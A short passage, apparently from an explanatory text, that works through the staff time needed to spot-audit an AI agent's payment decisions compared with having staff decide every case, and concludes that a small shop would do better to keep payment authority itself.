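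The fourth and fifth lines use the same audits. Ten audits a day at ten minutes each take 100 minutes, while having staff decide all 1,000 cases would take 83 hours. A shop with only 20 cases a day could decide every case itself in the same 100 minutes, so it would do better not to give the agent authority to pay.
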